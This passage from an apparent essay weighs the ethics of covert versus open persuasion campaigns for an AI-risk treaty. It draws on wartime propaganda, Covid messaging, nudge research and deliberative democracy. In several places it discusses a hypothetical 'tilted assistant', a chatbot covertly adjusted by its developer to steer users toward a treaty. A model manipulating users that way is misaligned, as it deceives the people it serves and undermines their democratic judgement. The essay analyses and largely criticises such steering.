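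Even a moderate loss of trust could do serious harm when a campaign concerns catastrophic risk. An agency that exaggerated one danger to win a treaty might need the public to believe its warning about a different pathogen ten years later. People would also distrust honest scientists who had nothing to do with the campaign, just as suspicion of atrocity stories extended to Polish and Jewish witnesses who had not invented the corpse factory story.

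### The hardest case

Britain needed American help again in 1940, but many Americans believed that British propaganda had tricked them into the previous war. The British government therefore avoided open propaganda in the United States at first. Because the earlier deception had made open persuasion harder, Britain had a reason to deceive Americans again. British Security Coordination, an intelligence office in New York under the Canadian businessman William Stephenson, worked in secret.

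According to the organisation's own history, written in 1945 and published in 1998, its staff planted stories through a news agency that it subsidised, spread rumours and used an American short-wave radio station. They helped groups that favoured intervention and harassed politicians who opposed it. They also arranged opinion polls with questions designed to produce pro-British answers. In October 1941 President Roosevelt announced that he had a secret German map dividing South America into vassal states. The map was probably a British forgery, though it is unclear whether Roosevelt knew this. One of Stephenson's staff later claimed to have drawn it.

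Many people who condemn these methods in general are reluctant to condemn them here. The campaign took place during the two years when Walzer thinks Britain faced a supreme emergency, and a Nazi victory would have been a catastrophe far beyond Britain. The people the campaign deceived were also Britain's potential rescuers. However, they were citizens of another democracy deciding whether to risk their own lives, and some of the politicians the campaign smeared were honest opponents of war.

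Whether the deception was necessary depends on what it added. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought it more important to help Britain than to stay out of the war rose from about a third in May 1940 to about 60% by the end of the year. During those months France fell, American radio reporters described the bombing of London, and American groups campaigned openly for aid. Stephenson's office was only beginning its work. Large majorities still opposed declaring war in 1941, and the United States entered only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it.

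A defender of covert campaigns can point to closer decisions. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended the terms of drafted soldiers by 203 votes to 202, so a covert campaign that changed a single vote could have kept the American army from largely dissolving. There is no good evidence that Stephenson's office changed that vote, but it cannot be ruled out. The office's own history is unreliable because an intelligence service has reason to exaggerate its success. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that a covert campaign might have been justified if open efforts had been failing, which they were not in 1940.

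No one faced the kind of penalty that Walzer calls for. The British government knighted Stephenson in 1945, and American voters did not learn the full story for more than fifty years.

### Frightened scientists

After the bombing of Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned openly to place atomic energy under international control. Under their own names, they wrote articles, lobbied Congress and spoke to churches and clubs. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was writing to frighten them and was frightened himself. That spring a group of scientists published *One World or None*, in which the physicist Philip Morrison described what an atomic bomb would do to New York.

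They used fear, but the danger was real. Morrison had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima. The scientists warned that America had no lasting secret to protect and that other countries might have the bomb within about five years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

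The claim in the title *One World or None* has held up less well, because the great powers have so far avoided nuclear war without a world government. Luck may have played a large part in that. But the scientists were more reliable on physics and on how quickly others could build a bomb than on which political arrangements people could survive. AI campaigners might likewise be right about how a system works but wrong that only their treaty can prevent disaster. Because the scientists signed their names and published their reasons, readers could accept their technical claims while doubting their political ones.

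The campaign helped win a 1946 law that put atomic energy in the United States under civilian rather than military control, but it did not achieve international control. Polls found that large majorities of Americans opposed sharing the bomb's secrets, and the Soviet Union rejected the American plan, which would have required inspections of Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs. Persuading every American voter would not have removed the Soviet objection.

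Fear was also hard to direct. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer argues that the anxiety the scientists encouraged later helped supporters of a larger American arsenal. People who fear a weapon may want a treaty, or they may want to have more of it than their enemy. An honest campaign cannot control which of these its audience prefers, and the same is true of warnings about AI when the audience also fears China.

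### Measures that outlast their reasons

The bombing of German cities continued for almost three years after it stopped being justified, in Walzer's view. The atomic bomb project also outlasted its original justification. Scientists had urged the American government to build the bomb because they feared a German one. They learned in November 1944 that Germany had made little progress, but the project went on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. Walzer argues that nuclear deterrence has since turned supreme emergency into a "permanent condition". *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends his permission to break the rules in an emergency as narrow, or "tightly cabined", but the permission would never expire if the danger were permanent.

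Legal powers can also persist. The Espionage Act of 1917 is still in force, and a national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in effect in 2025. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes the American system as vulnerable to abuse by presidents. The Fulcrum also cites Hungary's pandemic decrees and Turkey's state of emergency after an attempted coup. These examples are selected, and governments have given up many other emergency powers, so the examples show a serious risk that such powers will persist but don't show that they usually do.

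Most of the propaganda offices closed. Britain wound up its wartime information ministry soon after the armistice in 1918, and Creel's committee was gone by the end of 1919. In 1943 Congress restricted one while the war was still going on. It suspected the domestic branch of the Office of War Information of promoting Roosevelt, and Southern members objected to a pamphlet about Black Americans' part in the war. The House voted to abolish the branch, and a compromise left it with only $2.75 million and little ability to produce its own material. Some of the motives were partisan or racist, but the episode shows that a legislature can restrain a propaganda office even during a war whose cause it supports.

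Congress could do this because the office was visible and needed money every year. Secret work was harder to stop. In 1948 the British government set up the Information Research Department, which supplied anti-communist material to journalists without disclosing its source, and it lasted until 1977. The tilted assistant would be even harder to stop, because once a developer has adjusted a model to favour a treaty, keeping the adjustment costs almost nothing, and nobody outside the company could end it by cutting its budget.

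### Where the comparison with war fails

A war usually has an identifiable enemy, and its end gives the public an occasion to demand its ordinary rights back. The risk of an engineered pandemic has no such clear end. Even a successful treaty on AI would have to stay in force for as long as people could build the dangerous systems, so the people running a campaign that began as an emergency measure could always claim that public support still needed protecting.

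The evidence is also different. By interviewing Belgian refugees and counting graves, a careful inquiry could separate real killings from invented ones within a few years. A forecast of losing control over AI may stay unproven until it is too late to matter. This makes exaggeration easier to get away with, and it leaves sponsors no point at which they could be proved right.

Wartime propaganda also had a simpler task than a campaign for an AI treaty would. Creel wanted Americans to unite against Germany, and hatred of Germans served that purpose. To support a treaty, voters have to accept that a rival state might keep its word. A campaign that borrowed the methods of 1917 and blamed the danger on a foreign enemy might frighten people about AI while making them less willing to support an agreement with the country whose cooperation they need.

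## Necessity and proportionality in public health persuasion

A treaty campaign is more like a public health campaign than like war propaganda. A virus has no intentions, the danger can last for years, and officials often need help from people who face little risk themselves. Public health has the most developed ethics of official persuasion because health agencies have had to defend their methods in peacetime to doctors, courts and patients' groups.

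### Five conditions

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, ask when an agency may override values such as liberty, privacy and honesty to protect a population's health. They propose five conditions:

- Effectiveness: the policy will probably protect public health.
- Proportionality: its probable benefits outweigh the values it infringes and its other bad effects.
- Necessity: no less morally troubling policy would achieve the goal.
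- Least infringement: the agency keeps the infringement as small as the goal allows.
- Public justification: the agency explains the infringement to the people it affects, giving reasons they could in principle accept.

If paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as detaining them until they do, detention fails the necessity condition, however many infections it prevents. Anyone who favours detention has the burden of proof. They must believe in good faith that it is necessary and have reasons to support that belief, but they do not always have to try payments first.

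Some of the paper's ten authors thought the word "necessity" was too strong, but they agreed that effectiveness and proportionality are not enough. This matters especially for catastrophic risk, because huge stakes make proportionality easy to satisfy, so whether a campaign is justified depends mostly on the other conditions.

As an exception to public justification, Childress and colleagues allow agencies, in rare cases, to withhold some information temporarily, for instance when publicity about a cluster of suicides might do harm. A campaign about engineered pandemics could reasonably leave out how to make a pathogen. The exception is much harder to apply to hiding who is behind the campaign.

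Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that necessity and least infringement are logically the same condition. They point out that this condition compares only policies that work equally well. If a covert campaign worked better than an open one, necessity alone could not decide between them, and the sponsor would have to weigh the extra benefit against the extra wrong. On present evidence, open AI conversation has moved opinion further than covert steering, so this problem does not arise.

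### The intervention ladder

In *Public Health: Ethical Issues* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranked health policies by how much they limit choice. Policies higher on this "intervention ladder" need stronger justification.

| Step, from most to least intrusive | Example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of infectious patients |
| Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from food |
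| Use disincentives | Taxes on cigarettes |
| Use incentives | Tax breaks for buying bicycles |
| Change the default | Serving salad unless a customer asks for chips |
| Enable choice | Free help to stop smoking |
| Provide information | Advice to eat more fruit and vegetables |
| Do nothing, or monitor | Collecting statistics |

The labelled adviser belongs near "provide information", though it goes further than a neutral leaflet because it argues for one side. Its place could change depending on how the agency used it. Allen and Selgelid note that a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks would effectively be a ban. Similarly, a chatbot that opened automatically on every tax form and hospital booking page would be much harder to avoid than one on an agency's website.

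The tilted assistant most resembles a changed default, since users get the favourable arguments first unless they press for the others. The ladder would therefore rank it as less intrusive than a cigarette tax, which seems wrong. Smokers know about the tax and can vote against the government that imposed it, whereas users do not know that anyone has adjusted the assistant. The undisclosed messengers would rank as even less intrusive, because they would count as providing information. The ladder measures how many options a policy leaves open, so it misses methods that leave every option open but mislead people about them.

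### Fear appeals

Many health campaigns try to frighten people. In 2010 New York City ran a television advertisement warning that people with HIV faced higher risks of dementia, brittle bones and cancer. Some AIDS organisations complained that it stigmatised people with the virus.

In a 1987 article on government health campaigns, Ruth Faden distinguished persuading people with reasons from manipulating them, which is harder to justify. John Rossi and Michael Yudell argued in 2012 that persuasion itself needs to be justified. A message designed to produce one decision may omit facts that would lead some people to decide differently, and so infringe their autonomy without saying anything false. Rossi and Yudell accepted that persuasion is sometimes permissible, but thought health professionals too often take this for granted.

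In 2016, Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild gave a qualified defence of using fear in public health campaigns. They argued that public health ethics gives priority to the well-being of the population, which allows agencies to make people understand a risk "in their guts". They added that agencies must consider the burden on vulnerable groups, such as the people whom an advertisement about HIV might stigmatise.

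Whether a message is proportionate depends heavily on how large the danger is for the person who sees it. A picture of a diseased lung may bring a smoker's fear closer to the true risk, but it can move the fear of someone who smoked one cigarette at school further from it.

Frightening messages seem to work on average. A 2015 review of 127 papers by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that they shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations. A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok found only a handful of experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it, and measured behaviour. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act.

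A campaign for a treaty on superintelligence may only make people fatalistic if it frightens them without giving them anything useful to do. They can do little except write to a legislator, whereas people afraid of a virus can stay at home.

### The advisory paper of 22 March 2020

On 20 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through Britain, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) asked its behavioural science group, SPI-B, how many people were following the advice to keep apart and how to increase that number. SPI-B had poor information to work with. In its paper on adherence, it reported that 37% to 54% of the people covered by advice on protecting the vulnerable were still seeing friends or relatives from other households, but it did not know how well people were following the rules on household isolation.

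SPI-B's second paper, *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020*, listed ten ways to get the general public to keep their distance. One was to increase "the perceived level of personal threat" among the complacent, using "hard-hitting emotional messaging". The paper added that such messages must also make clear what people could do to reduce the threat if they are to be effective. It cited the review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok.

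The paper suggested that these people might be complacent because few people like them were dying. That undermines the proposal, since if a 25-year-old felt safe because the statistics correctly showed a low risk at that age, making them feel more threatened would have made their belief less accurate. The honest reason for them to stay at home was the danger to other people, and SPI-B listed appealing to people's responsibility to others as a separate option.

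SPI-B also rated every option on six criteria, three of which appear here:

| Option | Effectiveness | Side effects | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the sense of personal threat | High alongside other options | Could be negative | Uncertain |
| Increase responsibility to others | High alongside other options | Positive | Uncertain |
| Present protective actions positively | High alongside other options | Positive | Uncertain |
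| Build up community support | High | Positive | Positive |

The three kinds of message scored the same on the remaining criteria of acceptability, practicability and affordability. The appeal to personal threat was therefore no better than the other two on any criterion and worse on side effects. If the government had needed to pick one message, the appeal to personal threat would have failed the necessity condition on SPI-B's ratings.

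But SPI-B thought that some people respond to duty and others to personal risk, and that the options would work best together. Allen and Selgelid think the necessity condition is too strict in cases like this, because it could rule out a useful combination. Their argument supports frightening people only if doing so would have added to the effect of the other messages, and SPI-B's paper gave no estimate of that.

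Community support had the best ratings for effectiveness, side effects and fairness. It meant helping people get food, company and something to do at home, rather than sending them a message, though SPI-B was less sure that it was practicable and affordable. A treaty's sponsor could likewise ask whether opponents need compensation for lost work more than another argument.

SPI-B acknowledged that the paper was prepared in a hurry, with two members drafting it and nine commenting, and that much of the evidence was very recent and had not been peer reviewed.

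### What the government did

On the evening of 23 March 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a lockdown and told people to stay at home, protect the health service and save lives. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, published in November 2025, traces this slogan to Johnson's director of communications, Lee Cain, a small group of political advisers and an outside agency. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, told the Inquiry that he did not think the group had any particular involvement with specific campaigns. Critics who treat SPI-B's paper of 22 March as the blueprint for the government's advertising therefore go beyond the evidence.

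Any case for raising the sense of threat soon weakened. On 1 April, SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) described adherence as high. Still, in December 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, suggested in a private message that the government could "frighten the pants off everyone" with a new variant. According to openDemocracy (2023), Rubin told the Inquiry that SPI-B had explicitly advised against using fear when that variant appeared, and had argued against it "on multiple occasions". He said the group's advice "seemed to disappear into a black hole".

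In January 2021 more than forty psychologists and therapists complained to the British Psychological Society about their profession's part in frightening the public. The society defended the psychologists who had advised the government. Ruda (2022), who co-founded the government's behavioural science team, the "Nudge Unit", recalled being accused at a 2015 debate of supporting tactics fit for an authoritarian regime. He thought this was absurd at the time because his colleagues meant well. The pandemic persuaded him that well-intentioned democracies could also misuse behavioural science, though he still supported its use in public policy.

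The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that the "Stay Home" campaign had achieved its aim, since polling suggested that 94% of the public had seen and clearly understood it. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, it also rejected the criticism that the lockdown itself was wrong. Many of its criticisms of "Stay Home" concern people who stayed home more than the rules required. By May 2020, 56% of construction workers were not working, although the rules allowed them to. Victims of domestic abuse could legally leave home, but the government took almost three weeks to launch a campaign telling them so. In its later work on healthcare, the Inquiry found that the slogan may have suggested that healthcare was closed, contributing to a fall in hospital attendances, even for heart attacks.

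A proportionality test has to count the harm a message causes when it succeeds. If a campaign for an AI treaty made people afraid of AI in general, some might refuse an AI system that could have detected their cancer.

The Inquiry concluded that governments must explain risks together with their strategy and the actions people need to take. It quoted David Halpern, head of the Nudge Unit, on the slogan "Stay Alert", which replaced "Stay Home" in England in May 2020. He thought "Stay Alert" caused anxiety "with no clear call to action", which was "literally the worst possible combination". In its response, the UK Government listed a lack of clear public health messaging among the failings of the period.

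### How much nudges achieve

A campaign that barely works cannot justify much infringement, and early estimates of effectiveness are often too high. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and found an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this bias later that year, the estimate fell to 0.04, and the true average could be zero. Results varied widely, so some nudges may still work well. The evidence was stronger for changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default, than for nudges that only provided information.

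Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem by obtaining the full records of two American nudge units, which covered 126 trials and 23 million people. Nudges reported in academic journals had increased the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

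An increase of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile if it takes only a reworded letter. But suppose a treaty is five points short of a majority, and its sponsor plans a manipulative campaign that it expects to add 8.7 points. If the campaign adds only 1.4, the sponsor will have wronged the public and the treaty will still fail.

A well-known technique can also fail in a new setting. Sanders's *A classic nudge fails when it comes to Covid-19* describes a test of messages that stressed losses, which people usually find more motivating than equivalent gains. The messages did not make people think the lockdown should last longer, and some other results went in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

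It would be wrong to shrink the results of chatbot experiments by the same factor as those of the nudge studies that Mertens and colleagues collected, because conversations with chatbots are not nudges and the main experiments on them are much larger than most of those studies. But a sponsor should still expect chatbots to be somewhat less persuasive outside the laboratory.

### Less intrusive alternatives

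Whether a campaign is necessary depends partly on how its sponsor describes the goal. If the goal is to ratify a particular treaty by June, an open debate may look inadequate because people could reject it. A sponsor can make almost any method look necessary by including the desired answer in the goal. The fairer goal is to reduce the danger by some means the public will support, and several open methods could serve that goal.

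The simplest method is a public lecture with objections. At the Harvard event described in the first section, the author Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for about 13 more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that respondents' average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although most (61%) did not change their answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

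This is a large effect for one evening, but Kestin and Soares ran the survey themselves, had no control group and did not check whether the changes lasted. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take the overall rise in confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but it could equally mean that an hour with a good speaker leaves beginners too sure of themselves. An open event can mislead people too, though anyone in the room can object.

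A citizens' assembly gives people more time to consider an issue. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as chair. They spent five weekends on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and 64% voted to allow it without restriction as to reason. In the May 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Opinion had already been moving that way, so the assembly may not have changed many votes, but it showed hesitant politicians what informed citizens might accept. A treaty that the public supports but leaders avoid would face similar hesitation from politicians.

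AI can also help people discuss a question without steering them to an answer. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which an AI made suggestions during political conversations. People had a higher opinion of the conversations afterwards but did not change their views on policy.

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion, and the AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, which the AI then revised. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view.

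Each member of such a group still has to take part in person. Anthis and colleagues tested AI representatives that interview people and then negotiate for them. Each of 746 Americans helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways and rated their satisfaction with each out of 10. Satisfaction was 7.6 when they joined a discussion with four AI participants, 6.9 when they sent an AI representative, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. They rated sending a representative about as fair as taking part directly.

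The method has weaknesses that a treaty's sponsor or opponents could exploit. In nearly 6,000 discussions between AI representatives of simulated people, representatives instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less got more of what they argued for. One human participant felt that their representative had been "steamrolled", and 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Even so, participants chose which views their representatives argued for, whereas the sponsor of a persuasion campaign makes that choice.

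Nobody has shown that any of these methods would produce a treaty, or that a directed AI campaign would, so a sponsor cannot reject these methods just because they are unproven. The labelled adviser could run alongside all of them.

### When there is no time

Ireland took about a year and a half to get from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum. That would have been far too slow for pandemic decisions in March 2020. If infections double every four days, they grow about elevenfold during a two-week consultation. Delay does far less harm when the risk is steady from year to year, as the previous section's calculation showed.

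A deadline rules out an alternative only if the alternative would finish too late and the proposed campaign would finish in time. A sponsor who has a month before a laboratory trains a dangerous system can reasonably skip the citizens' assembly. But the tilted assistant would probably be too slow as well, since the covert experiment described earlier took eight weeks to achieve almost nothing. Open persuasion can be quick, as when Johnson announced the lockdown in a single televised address. A short deadline is therefore a much better reason to skip slow consultation than to deceive people.

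Urgency is also only a temporary excuse. Within ten days, SPI-B went from calling for a greater sense of threat to reporting high adherence. A sponsor who relies on urgency should keep checking whether the campaign is still needed, and start the slower methods at the same time.

### Where the comparison with health fails

A smoker who quits after seeing a frightening advertisement may gain years of life, and the advertiser can say that the smoker would have wanted this. A voter who comes to support a treaty gets no such personal benefit, because one vote hardly ever decides the outcome, and some voters would lose their jobs because of the treaty. Young people during the 2020 pandemic were in a similar position, which made appeals to their personal safety awkward.

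Health agencies also usually have better evidence than AI risk campaigners. Researchers had followed thousands of smokers for years before governments campaigned hard against smoking. Covid-19 was new, but evidence about it still improved faster than the government updated its slogans. SAGE had endorsed the importance of ventilation by 23 July 2020, but the government did not add "fresh air" to its main slogan until 29 March 2021, eight months later. Halpern told the Inquiry that he had "tried and lost the argument" for including it. Campaigners may take even longer to correct a forecast about superintelligence, because no laboratory result is likely to settle the question in a few months.

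Finally, a health ministry has to answer for what it does. The Covid-19 Inquiry read about 250 WhatsApp conversations in examining the British government and questioned ministers in public. After reports that Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had travelled across England during the lockdown, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell clearly in England, but confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments showed no similar drop. An AI developer that urged the public to support restraint while training a larger model would invite the same distrust, and the public could not vote its leaders out.

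## Democratic legitimacy and manufactured agreement

Good results do not by themselves give a sponsor the right to run a campaign, just as a good cause does not entitle someone to forge a neighbour's signature. Voters also use their opinions to judge the people who hold power over them, so a government that changes what the public thinks of its policy is influencing how it will be judged. If the policy is a mistake, fewer people will be in a position to notice.

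### Agreement among equals

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished two ways of using speech to get other people to cooperate. In strategic action, the speaker appeals to whatever fear or desire will move the listener. In communicative action, the speaker and listener try to agree that the goal itself is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that a speaker engaged in communicative action implicitly claims that her statement is true, that she means it and that it is right to make it in the circumstances. The listener may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must then give a reason.

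Strategic action can be open, as in a bargain, or concealed, as when one side only pretends to seek agreement. The tilted assistant is a concealed case. The labelled adviser is harder to classify because it gives reasons and invites challenges, but its instructions fix its conclusion, so even a decisive objection doesn't change the agency's position. The agency could partly fix this by publishing the best objections and changing its proposal when it has no good answer to them.

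In 1989 the American philosopher Joshua Cohen turned a similar ideal into a test of legitimacy. A political outcome passes if and only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. Participants must accept or reject proposals because of the reasons for them, and differences in wealth and power must not affect anyone's chance to contribute. Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes Cohen's ideal of settling common terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

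A sponsor might rely on the word "could" and argue that free and equal citizens could agree to the treaty, even if the actual voters supported it because someone had paid a streamer they like to praise it. But then the campaign adds nothing to the treaty's legitimacy, and the sponsor alone has decided what an ideal discussion would conclude. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen also requires that real arrangements give people some basis for confidence that joint reasoning will guide the use of power.

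In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson (2004) base their account of deliberative democracy on reciprocity. People who want to impose a law on others owe them reasons that they can understand and that anyone seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. Citizens need not master the science. They may rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions, provided there is also an independent reason to trust those experts, such as a good record or rival experts who check their work. Biologists warning about a pathogen could meet both conditions. Forecasters of superintelligence have no comparable record, so trust in them depends more on scrutiny from their rivals.

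Gutmann and Thompson's main example is the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the government relied partly on secret intelligence. They think such secrecy can be acceptable if there are good reasons for it and people can challenge the evidence later. Critics did challenge the evidence and found it inadequate, but by then nobody could undo the invasion. They were able to challenge it because the government had stated its reasons publicly. A campaign that used undisclosed messengers would give critics no official reasons to examine, even afterwards.

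Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, criticises attempts to get better decisions by bypassing what citizens believe. The review *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* describes the targets as blind deference to majorities, experts or randomly selected citizens. In a reply to critics, *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont writes that "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own", and imagines someone who accepts gene editing of human embryos only because most people do, and most people are probably right. This person doesn't know whether editing is acceptable because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks, and so cannot tell which of their other beliefs ought to change.

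A sponsor could answer that a persuasion campaign is not a shortcut because it changes what citizens believe, and Lafont's alternative to shortcuts is for citizens to change "one another's hearts and minds". This answer works fairly well for the labelled adviser, which gives people reasons they can connect to their other views. It fails for a voter who backs the treaty because everyone online seems to, since that voter has accepted the conclusion without the reasons for it. In Lafont's alternative, citizens also persuade each other, whereas in a campaign a sponsor that has already fixed its conclusion does all the persuading.

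### Habermas's tests and talk of extinction

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) apply Habermas's three tests of truth, sincerity and rightness to the warning that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. They conclude that the warning fails all three.

Their case on truth rests on denying that a machine could be intelligent. Drawing on the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, they argue that thinking belongs to living people who share a social world, and that looking for it in brain matter, let alone a computer, is a confusion. Even if they are right about the word "intelligence", the danger depends on what a system can do, and a program that isn't intelligent in their sense might still help someone design a pathogen.

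Westerstrand and colleagues offer circumstantial evidence about whether people who warn of AI catastrophe are sincere. Sam Altman warns of extinction while running OpenAI, which is trying to build the technology, and Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. This is good reason to ask what they stand to gain. But someone can fear a technology and still think it safer in their own hands, and Westerstrand and colleagues accept that some who give the warning believe it. Their example of Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, shows a clearer fault. In 2023 he told the United Nations that a statement by hundreds of AI developers and academics was an "expert consensus", without mentioning the experts who disagreed.

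Critics object on moral grounds that the warning relies on Western liberal assumptions and on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. They also think the warning draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. This objection has less force against a treaty whose supporters want to protect people alive today.

Westerstrand and colleagues are also too quick to treat a failed test as evidence of a "strategic game". A sincere speaker who says something false has made a mistake, and Habermas's remedy for a disputed claim is further argument. Their most useful point is that AI companies supply both the hopes and the fears about AI, and so influence the debate whichever prevails. A developer that campaigned through its own chatbot would extend that influence into millions of separate conversations.

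### The circularity objection

The complaint about manufactured agreement can be set out as an argument:

1. In a democracy, public approval authorises a policy.
2. The sponsor's campaign produced the approval for this policy.
3. A sponsor cannot authorise itself.
4. The approval therefore cannot authorise the campaign, and cannot fully authorise the policy.

The sponsor ran the campaign before the public approved it. A client can ratify a deal that an agent made without permission, and a defender might say that voters can likewise approve a campaign afterwards. But the law generally holds clients to such a ratification only if they knew the material facts, so by the same standard voters cannot ratify a campaign they don't know about.

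The word "fully" matters for the policy. Suppose that a campaign raises support for the treaty from 46% to 52%. Only about one supporter in nine owes their view to the campaign, but the treaty would have no majority without them. If support had risen from 60% to 66%, the treaty would have had a majority without the campaign. The objection is therefore most serious in close votes, where a campaign is most likely to decide the result.

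The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a similar principle for governments. According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), the principle holds that people's acceptance of a state's authority does not count if the state produced it through its own coercive power, for instance by indoctrinating students in compulsory schools. Those students would trust their instructors only because the instructors had taught them to.

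Aytac objects that such circular acceptance does not always mean that people are being dominated. Citizens may accept a government because they identify with it, and identify with it because of how it treats some other group. Their reason is poor even though the government has not coerced them. This distinction is relevant to AI developers, who cannot compel anyone to use a chatbot. The tilted assistant may not dominate its users in Williams's sense, but their approval would still be poor evidence that the treaty is good.

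A sponsor can also fake public approval without changing anyone's mind. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) point out that legislators use letters and emails to learn which issues their constituents care about most, and that AI can produce such messages in bulk. In an earlier experiment, they sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, who were only slightly less likely to answer emails written by AI than those written by people. Opinion polls are harder to fake this way, but a legislator who relied on emails might vote for a treaty in the mistaken belief that constituents had asked for it.

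### Which causes disqualify an opinion

The obvious reply to the circularity objection is that every opinion has causes. People get their politics from parents, teachers, employers and newspapers, and if having a cause disqualified an opinion, no election would authorise anything. Kennedy's 1963 campaign for the test ban treaty helped to produce the approval for it, and few people think this made the treaty illegitimate. Kennedy campaigned openly, and opponents such as the physicist Edward Teller told the Senate why they thought the treaty was dangerous.

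So the second premise has to concern particular kinds of cause. One way to identify them is to ask whether people would have agreed without the influence. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, attributes a similar test to Williams, which asks whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. The test is useful for force but not for persuasion, because every argument that changed someone's mind would fail it.

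A better test, also from Williams, is whether people would still have reason to agree once they learned how they had come to agree. A voter who learns that a chatbot convinced her with sound evidence still has the evidence. But if she supported the treaty because her neighbours seemed to, she loses that reason when she learns that the neighbours were automated accounts. In the example above, assuming that nobody else changed sides, the treaty would keep its majority only if more than two thirds of the converts stood by their view after learning about the campaign.

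However, actual reactions are an imperfect guide. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard told students how well they had distinguished real suicide notes from invented ones. The scores were made up, but even after the researchers said so, the students tended to keep judging their ability by them. Some manipulated voters would likewise keep a belief after losing their reason for it. Others might reject a sound argument out of anger that it came from a foreign government.

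In the experiments on conspiracy theories described earlier, a corrective conversation with the AI reversed the beliefs the AI had induced, which suggests that those beliefs would fail the test. But the correction was itself AI persuasion, so the experiments do not show what people would have concluded from disclosure alone.

### Lippmann, Bernays and Dewey

Some critics of democracy doubt that the public has much independent judgement for a campaign to undermine. The American journalist Walter Lippmann, who had written propaganda leaflets for the army in 1918, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to "pictures in our heads" of a world too large for them to know directly. He had evidence that newspapers could make those pictures inaccurate. In 1920 he and Charles Merz had found that the *New York Times* reported 91 times in two years that the Bolshevik government had fallen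 or was about to.

Lippmann wrote that modern psychology and communications were improving an old art, "the manufacture of consent". He described it more as a danger than as a method to recommend. His remedy was to have independent experts inform officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he limited the role of ordinary citizens mostly to supporting or removing those officials.

In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Edward Bernays argued that leaders often cannot wait for the public to understand an urgent decision, and must sometimes lead people towards socially useful goals. He called this "the very essence of the democratic process, the freedom to persuade and suggest". A sponsor who fears a catastrophe within two years could make the same argument. But the method worked for any client. In 1929, while working for American Tobacco, Bernays arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter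 parade, presented it as a demonstration for equality, and hid the company's role.

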